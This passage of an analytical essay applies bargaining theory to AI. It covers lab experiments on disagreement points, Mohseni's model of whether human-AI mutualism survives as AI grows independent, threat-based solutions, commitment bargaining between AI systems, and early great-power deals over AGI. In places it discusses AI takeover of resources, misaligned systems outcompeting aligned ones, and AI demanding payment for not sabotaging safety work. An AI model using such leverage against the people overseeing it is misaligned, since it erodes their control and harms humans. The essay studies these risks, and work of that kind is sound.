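Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the two methods in a laboratory and found that treating the outside option as a floor predicted the outcomes better than the conventional method. This supports their account of outside options, but people who simply like equal splits would also ignore an option worth 30 out of 100.

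Later experiments suggest that this preference is strong. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, gave pairs of people in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens whose eggs earned them real money. If a pair did not agree, each person received a fixed number of hens. Across 12 versions of the problem, the agreements were closest on average to an equal split of the money, adjusted only as much as needed so that neither person did worse than without a deal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions matched the agreements poorly. Some people accepted an equal split when they could have earned more by refusing, although this was rare when it meant giving up 62% or more of what they would have had.

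When two people who are indifferent to risk divide a fixed sum, all the well-known solutions imply that raising one person's payoff without a deal by £1 should raise their share of a deal by 50 pence. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that it raised their share by only about half that much. In their later experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), pairs divided £10, and each person's payoff without a deal depended on how many strings of letters they had turned into numbers. People still responded less than the theory predicts when neither could get more than £5 without a deal. When one person could get more than £5 and the two were free to exchange offers, they responded almost as much as it predicts.

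In these experiments, people received the no-deal payoffs automatically when time ran out, so in theory the payoffs should have fully affected the split, not just set a minimum for each party. People seem to start from an equal split and move away from it only when it would cost someone too much. Governments and firms have more at stake than students, and may be less willing to give up an advantage for equality.

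### Humans bargaining with AI

The choice of baseline matters most when one party is much stronger than the other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines the hope that humans and advanced AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which each partner does better than it would without the other. Mohseni calls what each partner would have without the other its no-interaction baseline, which for humans is their position before AI.

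Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which can be worse than what it had before AI existed. If negotiations with a powerful AI failed, humans could lose land, energy and materials. A deal can therefore be peaceful, efficient and better for both sides than disagreement, yet leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

In Mohseni's model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. Human utility is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and s was 1, so their utility was about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach 0.63 with a smaller share, x_h. If s is 3, for example, x_h is ⅓.

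The AI's output is κ(1 − x) if humans get at least a share x̄, which is the minimum needed to sustain the work and infrastructure they supply. If they get less, its output is only θκ(1 − x). The AI's utility is (1 − α) times its output plus α times human utility. The parameters are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability, measured as output per unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence, from 0 (useless without humans) to 1 (humans add nothing) |
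| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labour and infrastructure working |
| s | The productivity of resources in human hands |
| α | The AI's alignment, meaning the weight it gives to human utility |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI utility that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| p | The AI's bargaining weight |

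The weighted Nash solution then determines the agreement. Mohseni treats using this solution as a modelling choice, because Nash's axioms require a convex feasible set, and the jump in the AI's output at x̄ may make the set non-convex.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all, so α is 0. Without them it produces θκ. If it gives them a share x that keeps them productive, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the exchange only if x is less than 1 − θ, while humans are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

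θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Capability, κ, multiplies the AI's output both with and without humans, so it cancels out. If x_h is ⅓ and x̄ is 0.05, the limit on θ, the AI's independence, is ⅔. At θ = 0.5, any human share between ⅓ and ½ leaves both sides better off than they would be alone. At θ = 0.7, the AI would give up at most 0.3, which is less than the ⅓ humans would need to match what they had.

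Meeting this condition makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. As p approaches 1, the AI gives humans only enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement utility, whichever is more. If humans would lose half their pre-AI utility in a breakdown, a deal could leave them with about half of it even when the AI can do nothing without them. In Mohseni's main illustration, the AI's bargaining weight rises with its independence, and exchange stops protecting humans when θ is only about 0.34.

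Humans can also have leverage because they could impose costs on the AI. If the AI no longer needs humans and doesn't care about them, they can stay above their pre-AI position only if γ is greater than x_h. Even then the relationship is not mutualism, because the AI would do better without them.

Otherwise humans have to rely on the AI's alignment. For an AI that doesn't need humans, Mohseni proves that its degree of alignment, α, must be at least κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63), whichever bargaining solution applies. If x_h is 0.1, this minimum is 0.61 for κ = 10 and 0.99 for κ = 1,000. The figures depend on the units of utility, but in any fixed units the minimum approaches perfect alignment if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals. In simulations where the value of the AI's goal did not grow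 with its capability, no case required α to be 0.9 or more.

Mohseni also repeated part of the analysis with three unweighted rules: the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions. For θ above 0.8, where the AI hardly needs humans, the median alignment required was between 0.96 and 0.98 under all three, so changing the rule does little to help humans.

Alignment might not last, either. If AI systems spread faster when they keep more resources, and aligned systems leave 10% of theirs to humans, then misaligned systems that leave nothing will take over unless they can expect to lose at least 10% of their resources in penalties.

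The pessimistic forecast depends on Mohseni's assumptions that as AI becomes more capable, its independence and bargaining weight rise, humans lose more from conflict, and the losses humans can impose shrink relative to what the AI can produce. Growing independence is plausible if AI can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. But if new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI may continue to depend on humans.

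### Which humans keep their leverage

Humans are really many parties, who may compete with each other. If any of several identical groups could supply something the AI needs, they will undercut each other until the price gives the supplier no more than its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. The two interchangeable labs in the Shapley example were in a similar position. Suppliers keep leverage only if the AI cannot get the input elsewhere, either because there is only one supplier or because the suppliers act together.

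Mohseni calculates an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing power. This elite stays above its pre-AI position with no alignment until θ reaches about 0.92. To do the same, everyone else needs α to be at least 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The results differ because Mohseni gives the elite more bargaining weight and a lower cost of conflict. When everyone has the elite's values for both, the rest of the population needs no alignment at θ = 0.5. The example illustrates how unequal bargaining positions could affect each group, but it doesn't show that control of computing power would produce that inequality. Competition between suppliers is one reason to expect most people to have less bargaining weight.

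If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the stronger party in the model is the group of people who control it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. If a government or company no longer needs people's labour or taxes, those people have much less to withhold in a negotiation. Restricting access to chips would keep some humans in control of AI, but the rest would benefit only if those in control chose or were forced to share.

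### Objections to the model

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the limited supply of AI would be used for what it does best. Mohseni accepts that humans might still add something, but replies that their contribution must be worth more than the share they need. Competition between AIs for human partners could raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, which falls to zero as θ approaches 1.

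Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between cells and the mitochondria inside them. Mohseni argues that they last because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their job, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Humans could survive as domesticated animals do, but people who hope for mutualism want something better.

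If AI makes the economy enormous, a tiny fraction of it could keep humans richer than they are now. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the alignment needed, and that it stays clearly below 1 if human productivity grows as fast as AI's capability. But an AI with no concern for humans would still have no reason to give up even a little for them. Whether a little concern would be enough depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable, a premise Mohseni admits could be false.

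An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. If it takes nothing they have, they keep their pre-AI position without a deal. Mohseni accepts this too, but replies that the AI could harm humans without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. That is reasonable if the AI's goals are open-ended. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI systems will want, which bargaining theory takes as given.

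The economist Robin Hanson suggests that humans could live on income from what they own if all parties respect the same laws. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce those laws after humans have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces them, it matters how much that AI cares about humans, and if AIs are instead built to obey the laws, that is a form of alignment.

### Can a baseline be principled?

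Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline because the people who hope for mutualism say that AI will leave humans better off. Mohseni does not claim that this baseline is the right standard of fairness, and other questions may need a different baseline.

To predict an agreement, we need to know what would happen without one, which is a factual question but a hard one to answer in the case of AI. The economists Joan Esteban and József Sákovics have a theory that derives the disagreement point from how the parties would resolve an open conflict. But an answer of this kind describes the parties' power without justifying it. It favours whoever would win the conflict, and gives the parties a reason to make disagreement worse for each other.

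Choosing a fair baseline requires a view about who is entitled to what, and bargaining theory doesn't supply one. The argument therefore moves from the shares to the entitlements behind them. Today's holdings are a fair baseline only if people are entitled to what they now have, and the equal claim per person is fair only if AI is a common inheritance. The problem is even plainer when the parties are competing moral views in one person's mind. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) points out that there may then be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

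This can still be progress, because the parties can use separate baselines for fairness and power. They could choose a division on moral grounds and treat the real alternative only as a floor, like an outside option. With an equal claim per person, A would get 2,000 units, more than the 1,585 at which it values a race. If A's chance of winning rose from 80% to 85%, it would value the race at 2,512 units, and B would have to give up another 512. An even split would need no adjustment, because A would still prefer its 5,000 units to racing.

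A might agree to this method and still insist on the even split, which would give it 3,000 units more than if each person had an equal claim. It would then have to argue that the two governments deserve equal shares even though one represents four times as many people as the other.

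## Threats, and parties with no power to threaten

A party can improve its bargaining position by making disagreement worse for someone else. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover this. Each party first commits to a threat, an action it will take if talks fail. The threats together set the disagreement point, and the parties then settle on the Nash solution relative to that point.

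Suppose A and B hold 10 units each, could have 100 between them with a deal, and value units linearly. Without threats, they split the surplus of 80 equally and end up with 50 each. Now suppose A commits to an act if there is no deal, perhaps a cyberattack on B's data centres, that would reduce A's holdings by 5 units and B's by 20. The disagreement point becomes 5 for A and −10 for B, so the surplus grows to 105 and each party gets 52.5 on top of its disagreement point. A ends up with 57.5 and B with 42.5, so A gains 7.5 units from the threat without carrying it out.

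If s is the total with a deal, and t_A and t_B are the payoffs if both parties carry out their threats, then

A's payoff = ½s + ½(t_A − t_B).

A therefore wants t_A − t_B as large as possible, and B wants it as small as possible. Making a threat changes a party's share by half of the harm it would do to the other party minus the harm it would do to the party making it. Threatening an attack that would harm A by 25 and B by 20 would lower A's share by 2.5, so A would not threaten it.

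The theory assumes that A is committed to attacking if talks fail. Without that commitment, A would rather keep the 5 units than attack, and B might guess this.

### The coco value

Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten also proposed solutions in which parties choose their threats. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major solutions of this kind coincide when two parties can pay each other and value money linearly. Their name for the common answer, the coco value, comes from splitting the situation into a cooperative part and a competitive part:

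A's coco value = (largest possible u_A + u_B)/2 + (value to A of a contest over (u_A − u_B)/2).

The cooperative part gives each party half of the largest total. In the competitive part, the parties imagine a contest in which each tries only to get ahead of the other, and the result determines a payment between them. For A and B, each party gets 50 from the first part, and B pays A 7.5 in the second.

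An earlier draft, Kalai and Kalai's *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), gives an example with a man and a woman who sell hot dogs and can each work at the airport or the beach. He knows whether the day will be sunny, but earns 20 cents per hot dog. She earns $2 per hot dog, but doesn't know the weather. Acting separately, he expects to make $10.30 and she expects to make $88. If he shares his forecast and leaves her the better location, they make $182 together, and the coco value gives him $55 and her $127.

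Without any threats, he would get about $52 of his $55 from splitting the gain over what they make separately. The rest comes from his ability to threaten to follow her to the airport on sunny days and take half her customers, even though he would earn more at the beach. Doing this would cost him $2.30 and her $8 on average, and he gets half the difference, $2.85.

### Threats among many parties

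*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the idea to any number of parties by combining it with the Shapley value. It measures each coalition's strength by how far ahead of all the other parties it could get in a contest against them.

In one example, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves. The regulator's position is worth 25% of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42% together, but if either one's approval is enough, they are worth about 8% together. As the number of people who can each block production grows, their combined share grows to nearly all of the output. A large AI project that needs chips, land, electricity and permits from separate suppliers could face demands from many parties that can each block it.

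If a regulator who refused for no good reason could expect a punishment worth half the lost output, the position would be worth about 6% instead of 25%. Kohlberg and Neyman present these figures as a measure of the temptation to extract bribes, and they are better suited to that than to setting fair pay.

The null-player axiom still applies, so a party with no stake and no influence gets nothing.

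### Rules that give threats no reward

If threats raise a party's share, parties have a reason to develop worse threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out that under the coco value, someone who finds a costless way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it. In the example with 100 units, A would spend up to 7.5 units developing its cyberattack. If B then developed an equally effective one, each would again get 50 units, minus what it had spent.

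Diffractor blames the axiom that gaining an option never lowers a party's payoff. Nash relied on a version of it too, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). But extra options can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel will win against any sensible opponent. If that driver could swerve, the opponent would start demanding that they do.

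One alternative is to count only the actions each party would want to take if talks failed, given what the other was doing. A would not choose to lose 5 units, so the attack no longer counts and the split returns to 50 each. But there are often several such fallback outcomes, and each party will argue for the one that suits it. A reader of Diffractor's post defended the original approach, arguing that if parties can choose their whole policy in advance, committing to a harsh response may be sensible, so the threat isn't a bluff that others can ignore.

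The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") is a more elaborate proposal, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022. In the simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose a firm can run its data centre loudly, which earns it 10 and costs the nearby town 20, or quietly, which earns it 8 and costs the town nothing. The combined total is larger if the firm runs it quietly. Under the ROSE value, the firm gets the 10 it would have earned by considering only its own interests, so the town pays it 2 to run quietly.

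Now suppose the firm installs a siren that would earn it nothing and cost the town 100:

| Firm's options | Firm, coco | Town, coco | Firm, ROSE | Town, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud or quiet | 19 | −11 | 10 | −2 |
| Loud, quiet or siren | 54 | −46 | 10 | −2 |

The siren is worth 35 to the firm under the coco value but nothing under the ROSE value, because the firm would never sound it for its own benefit.

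When both parties can act, a random draw decides which of them goes first. If it is A, A chooses an action, works out what B would get by responding selfishly, and pays B just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. Let E_A be the most that A can keep in this way, and E_B the most that B could keep by going first. The party that goes first gets its E, the other gets the rest of the largest total, and the average over the two orders is

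A's ROSE value = ½s + ½(E_A − E_B).

A threat to hurt B whatever B does lowers the total and B's selfish payoff by the same amount, so E_A stays the same.

The rule is still vulnerable to conditional threats. If A can arrange to hurt B only when B fails to do what A wants, B's selfish payoff falls, but the total may not. A then gains something, though the gain depends on how much A benefits from B's compliance, not on how much the threat would hurt B. Extending the rule to three or more parties is also complicated, because the obvious extension can leave a party with less than it could guarantee itself alone.

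For AI, the rule's most serious drawback may be that it can treat an ordinary refusal to sell as a threat. Suppose a newspaper's archive is worth 30 to an AI lab and would cost the newspaper nothing to share. If we model sharing as the newspaper's choice alone, the ROSE value gives the newspaper nothing, because it has no selfish reason to refuse. If we model the sale as a joint act that needs both parties, the newspaper gets 15. So somebody has to decide which refusals are legitimate before using the rule, and that decision matters more than the formula for people whose only leverage is refusal.

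### Bargaining by commitment

In Nash's model, the parties compete over threats but accept the same rule for dividing the surplus. But a party that could commit to a threat could presumably commit to a demand as well.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes bargaining of this kind between AI systems. The model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI. It starts from the possibility that AI systems could make credible commitments that humans can't, perhaps because others could inspect how they work.

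Each system chooses a program to bargain for it. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight over any disagreement. Before the programs are final, each system can commit to limits on its program, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. Once both know which programs they face, the programs state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If one has locked in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other for 70%, there is no deal, and each does what it said it would.

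DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems reach the Nash solution, any other cooperative solution, or even an equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. To reach an equilibrium, the systems must predict each other's commitments correctly, but they have to make some commitments while still uncertain. A system may even avoid learning what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing to a high demand. This is risky because the other may be doing the same.

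The model doesn't predict how often such systems would fail to agree, and it leaves out private information, reputations and the choices of the people who build the systems. Still, it identifies a gap in the axiomatic theory, which describes what a reasonable agreement looks like but doesn't explain why independently built systems would all aim for the same one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this problem. Each bargaining solution favours somebody, so choosing one is itself a bargaining problem. The article compares this to the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe.

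### Is a threat a claim of justice?

The philosophical dispute about threats goes back to Richard Braithwaite's 1954 lecture, published in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In his example, two musicians, Luke and Matthew, live in adjoining flats with thin walls and can practise only at the same hour. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather both play than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

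Matthew gets more evenings because noise bothers him less, so he loses less if bargaining breaks down. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that such a threat advantage is no basis for justice. Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025) quotes Rawls's later view that a fair agreement must "eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. Brian Barry developed the criticism in *Theories of Justice* (1989), arguing that a settlement based on bargaining power may be prudent to accept, but that this doesn't make it just.

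The objection is convincing against A's 7.5 units, which A did nothing to earn and B owes only because A prepared to attack. How far the objection extends is less clear, because Rawls's principle would also cover a lead in AI that comes from a country's inherited wealth, and many people would regard that lead as a legitimate advantage.

David Gauthier's baseline excludes gains made by worsening another's position. This removes the cyberattack and restores the even split, but lets A benefit from a lead it won without harming anyone. He argued that a deal based on coercion would be unstable as well as unfair, since its victims would have no reason to keep to it once the coercion stopped. This answers the objection about threats but not the one about weakness, and Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

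The economist Ken Binmore agreed with Rawls that people judge fairness by imagining that they don't know which party they will be, but he thought they use this device to choose among deals that the parties would keep without an outside enforcer. On this view, the parties' power limits which deals they can choose from. A would have 10 units if it walked away, so it could keep to an even split that gave it 50 but would not keep to a deal that gave it 8.

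Binmore is right that an unenforceable division is of little use to anyone. But someone who gets nothing under every stable deal can still complain of injustice, and the fact that no better deal would last doesn't refute the complaint. It only means that the remedy has to change what the parties can do.

### Those with little to withhold

Removing the reward for threats does not protect people from what a stronger party wants to do anyway. Suppose a firm would gain 100 by automating its work, its workers would lose 10, and they have no way to stop it. The coco and ROSE values both give the firm 100 and the workers −10, so the workers get no compensation, although the firm could easily afford it. If the workers would lose 110, automation would do more harm than good overall. The workers would then pay the firm not to automate, 100 under the ROSE value and 105 under the coco value.

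Animals and future people are in a worse position because they can't pay. If a project would benefit the present generation by 100 and harm future people by 110, future people can't pay the present generation to drop it, so it goes ahead. Future people also can't refuse to work, walk out of talks or punish anyone for breaking a promise to them.

Poor states usually have something to withhold, such as minerals, sites for data centres or votes in international bodies. Some could also host developers who want to avoid safety rules. A division based on threats would reward a state for being able to host these developers and give nothing to an equally poor state that could not, which would be unfair and create a bad incentive.

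AI systems might also belong on the list if they have interests that matter morally, which is an open question. DiGiovanni includes payment for AI labour, and for promises not to sabotage safety work, among the things AI systems might bargain over. A system under its owner's complete control could not demand either payment, so a rule based on threats would start to count its interests only once it had become dangerous enough to commit sabotage. Such a rule could also ignore human interests if humans lost their leverage over AI.

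### Why would the strong accept a remedy?

A guaranteed floor is the simplest remedy, but its effect depends on whether it still holds when talks fail. If the deal between A and B promised each at least 10 units, B would gain nothing, because it already gets 42.5. But if somebody guaranteed B its 10 units even when talks failed, A's attack would take 5 units from A and none from B. Threatening to attack would lower A's share to 47.5, so A would drop the threat. Such a floor needs an enforcer that A can't defy, and A has no selfish reason to help create one.

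If a third country, C, has nothing to withhold, a guaranteed minimum share for it depends on goodwill, though perhaps only a little. In the race example, the Nash solution gave A 7,848 units. Suppose C has 10 units and its utility is also logarithmic. If A gave C 1% of its share, A's utility would fall by about 0.004 and C's would rise by about 0.95. A would agree to this if it weighted C's utility at even half a percent of its own. If A didn't care about C at all, or valued its thousandth unit as much as its first, the case for giving would be much weaker or disappear.

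Bargaining weights based on population would give large, poor countries a larger share. A had a quarter as many people as B in the earlier examples, so A's weight is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. In the race, this cuts A's share under the Nash solution from 78% to about 56%. A would still prefer the deal to racing, since it values the race at only 1,585 units. But A would prefer the unweighted deal, and B can get the weights only if A believes B would otherwise refuse to sign.

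Weights also change which threats benefit the party making them. With 100 units to share, A gets 26 under these weights whether or not it threatens the cyberattack. A now gains from a threat only if carrying it out would harm B more than four times as much as it would harm A. B can gain even from a threat that would harm B almost four times as much as A. Population weights would therefore protect populous countries from threats and let them gain more from their own.

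Population weights do little for parties that the others don't need. A and B can share 100 units without C, so if C's population entitled it to half the surplus, A and B would make a deal that left C out. The weights also don't work well for future people. If future people outnumber the living a hundred to one, they would be entitled to about 99% of the surplus, and no living party would agree to that.

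Future people and animals would need a trustee to bargain for them. A trustee with a veto would have real power, like the regulator whose approval was worth a quarter of the output. But it could also sell its approval for its own benefit, and those it represented could not object. Penalties for corruption would reduce this temptation. Requiring approval from several trustees would increase it, because each could block the whole deal.

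A veto also gives a trustee leverage only to the extent that the trustee is willing to use it. If blocking a deal would lead to a dangerous race, a trustee for future people might have to approve almost any terms, and A and B would know this. A and B would more readily accept a trustee that could inspect their plans and object in public but not block them. Such a trustee would mainly influence governments whose voters already cared about the people or animals it represented.

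## Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

A power that has already won a race for transformative AI has little selfish reason to share the gains. While the race is still open, each power could lose, so each may be willing to give up part of a possible victory in return for protection if it loses. Forethought argues that such deals have to come early, because once there is a clear leader, little risk remains to insure against.

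### The argument for an early deal

Forethought takes the United States and China as its two powers and assumes that, without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take control of almost all future resources. It also assumes that both dislike risk, agree on each side's chance of winning, and can find a way to enforce a deal if they sign one.

In Forethought's version of the race between A and B, each power is equally likely to win. Racing gives each an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split gives each 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

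If the leader's chance of winning is p, the leader finds the race as good as 10^(4p) units and the other power finds it as good as 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is the rest of the 10,000 units:

| Leader's chance of winning | Race is worth to leader | Race is worth to other power | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

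Both powers prefer an even split to racing as long as each has a chance of winning between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, both still prefer some deal to racing, but it has to give the likelier winner a larger share.

The surplus also tends to shrink with time. If both powers learn from the same information and interpret it sensibly, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, but they will move. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, and news next year is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus is 8,409 units today and will then be either 6,016 or 9,353, which averages 7,685. The average falls from any starting point, because a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward them increases it.

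The leader may still want to hold out. If the powers always share the surplus equally in resources, the leader gets 5,789 units today, or either 6,989 or 5,308 if it waits. It values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 6,091. The trailing power gets 4,211 today and values waiting at only 3,759, so it should raise its offer to the leader, perhaps to 6,100, which both would prefer to waiting. Under the Nash solution, the trailing power wouldn't need to raise its offer, because the leader would get 7,848 units today and would value waiting at slightly less, 7,805.

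### How timing changes the answer

Economists call an evaluation ex ante if it comes before people learn how an uncertain event turns out, and ex post if it comes afterwards, as Mongin and Pivato explain. The same bargaining solution can give different answers at the two times. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year one power, equally likely to be either, will have a 90% chance of winning. The last column shows the guaranteed units that each power would find as good as waiting:

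| Solution | Each power's units now | Leader's units later | Other power's units later | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5,000 | 8,489 | 1,511 | 3,581 |
| Nash | 5,000 | 8,847 | 1,153 | 3,194 |
| Equal gains in log utility | 5,000 | 9,994 | 6 | 251 |

Only the largest-total solution gives the same division before and after the powers know who will lead. Two powers that plan to use any other rule have a strong reason to apply it before they know.

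Researchers have studied which bargaining rules always reward settling early. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes an axiom called disagreement point concavity. It requires that every party do at least as well by settling now, using the expected disagreement point, as it can expect to do by waiting to learn the real one.

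The equal-gains solution satisfies this axiom. Suppose two disagreement points are equally likely. The average of the two later outcomes is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and it gives both parties the same gain over the average disagreement point. The best equal-gains outcome available now is therefore at least as good for both parties. Youngsub Chun and William Thomson proved a converse in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1990). Any rule that meets this axiom and is weakly efficient, continuous and unaffected by outcomes that some party would refuse keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio.

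The Nash solution can fail the axiom. Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, 0.4) or (0.4, 0). If the parties wait to learn which it is, the Nash solution gives (0.8, 1.2) or (1, 1), which averages (0.9, 1.1). If they settle now, using the average disagreement point (0.2, 0.2), it gives (1, 1), so the second party would rather wait.

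The failure comes from the sharp corner at (1, 1). *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) uses a weaker axiom that exempts such corners and otherwise requires timing to make no difference when the average of the later outcomes is efficient. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, symmetry, independence of scale and the same two technical conditions. For problems with smooth frontiers, *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (De Clippel, 2004) singles out the Nash solution with just two axioms. The agreement must stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it, and each party must get at least its average payoff from a lottery over who dictates the outcome. For two parties, *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) places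 equal gains and the Nash solution in a single family of "linear" solutions.

The powers may also be unsure what AI will make possible. Suppose an advance will suit either A, giving a feasible set with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), or B, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). Each is equally likely, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the powers wait to learn which before bargaining, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give (1.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 1.5), an average of (1, 1). If they bargain in advance, both solutions give everything to whichever power the advance suits, so each has an expected utility of 1.5. The equal-gains solution also gives each power an expected 1.5 in advance, but only 0.75 if they wait. The largest-total solution gives everything to the favoured power in both cases.

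Myerson proved two theorems about this kind of uncertainty. The first uses a linearity condition, which requires the choice made in advance to equal the average of the later choices. Any efficient rule that satisfies it must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. The second theorem replaces linearity with a concavity condition, under which settling in advance may help the parties but can't hurt any of them. Only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition along with efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

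*Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two parties, the rules that pass the first test are exactly the utilitarian rules that break ties in an egalitarian way. The rule Peitler favours, which adds up the parties' gains, each measured as a fraction of that party's largest possible gain, passes a weaker version of the test. According to *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with weak linearity in Nash's axioms yields this rule.

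These results support settling early under most rules. They don't show that the parties will keep to the settlement, and in the last example one party has agreed to end up with nothing.

### How far the assumptions can bend

The surplus depends most on risk aversion, since two powers that valued resources linearly would have none to share. It is still large if the powers are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies. If utility is the square root of resources, each power values an even race the same as a guaranteed 2,550 units, and the surplus is about 4,900 units.

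The powers don't have to agree exactly on the odds. With logarithmic utility, each could be 92% sure of its own victory and both would still prefer an even split to racing. With square-root utility, the limit is 70%. So a deal can survive much more overconfidence when both governments are very cautious than when they are bolder.

Some governments may be unwilling to put a probability on winning. Bossert and Peters study parties that judge a rule by the smaller of the two gains it might give them. By this standard, a rule is efficient only if a change in the disagreement point never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. Equal gains meets this condition, but in the race it would leave whoever fell behind with 6 units if the odds were 90–10. A cautious government would surely care more about ending up with 6 units than about its gain over racing.

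The race might not have a decisive winner either. If the winner got 8,000 units and the loser 2,000, each power would value an even race at 4,000, and the surplus would be only 2,000. If instead the race had a decisive winner but also a 10% chance of leaving both powers with 1 unit, each would value it at 63. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the danger is worse, since they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be uncontrollable. They want the United States and China to lead a halt to its development instead of dividing the proceeds.

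### The commitment problem

Enforcement is the weakest of the four assumptions. Suppose the powers agree on an even split, and one of them later finds that it has a 99% chance of winning a race. It would then value racing at 9,120 units, so it would have a strong reason to break the deal or demand a new one. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken deals in this way.

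If both powers foresee this, the early deal is worth very little to them. Suppose the odds are even now but will shift to 99 to 1 in favour of one power or the other, and the leader can then dictate terms. The leader will leave the other power about 1.1 units and keep the rest. Today, each power values this prospect at about 105 units, hardly more than the 100 it would get from racing.

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have used the same problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Suppose A will have a 99% chance of winning next year, but B could keep the race even by sabotaging A's projects now. Sabotage is worth up to 100 units to B, but if B waits, it will be offered only about 1.1. A would gladly promise B 5,000 units to hold off, but next year A would have no reason to keep the promise. A can't compensate B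 in advance because it has only 10 units today. So B sabotages A's projects, although both powers would prefer a deal they could enforce.

Private parties can use courts to enforce some deals. Forethought describes two people who will each have either 100 units or 10, depending on how rich AI makes society, with both outcomes equally likely. Annie's utility is linear in resources and Bob's is logarithmic. Suppose Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the rich case and she agrees to pay him 8 in the poor one. Her prospects were worth as much to her as a guaranteed 55 units, and the deal raises that to 66. Bob's rise from 31.6 to 35.5. They could secure the deal by putting existing wealth in escrow. But if most future wealth arrives as a windfall, they would have to pledge income they don't yet have a right to, and common-law courts generally won't enforce such a pledge.

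### Ways to hold a leader to its word

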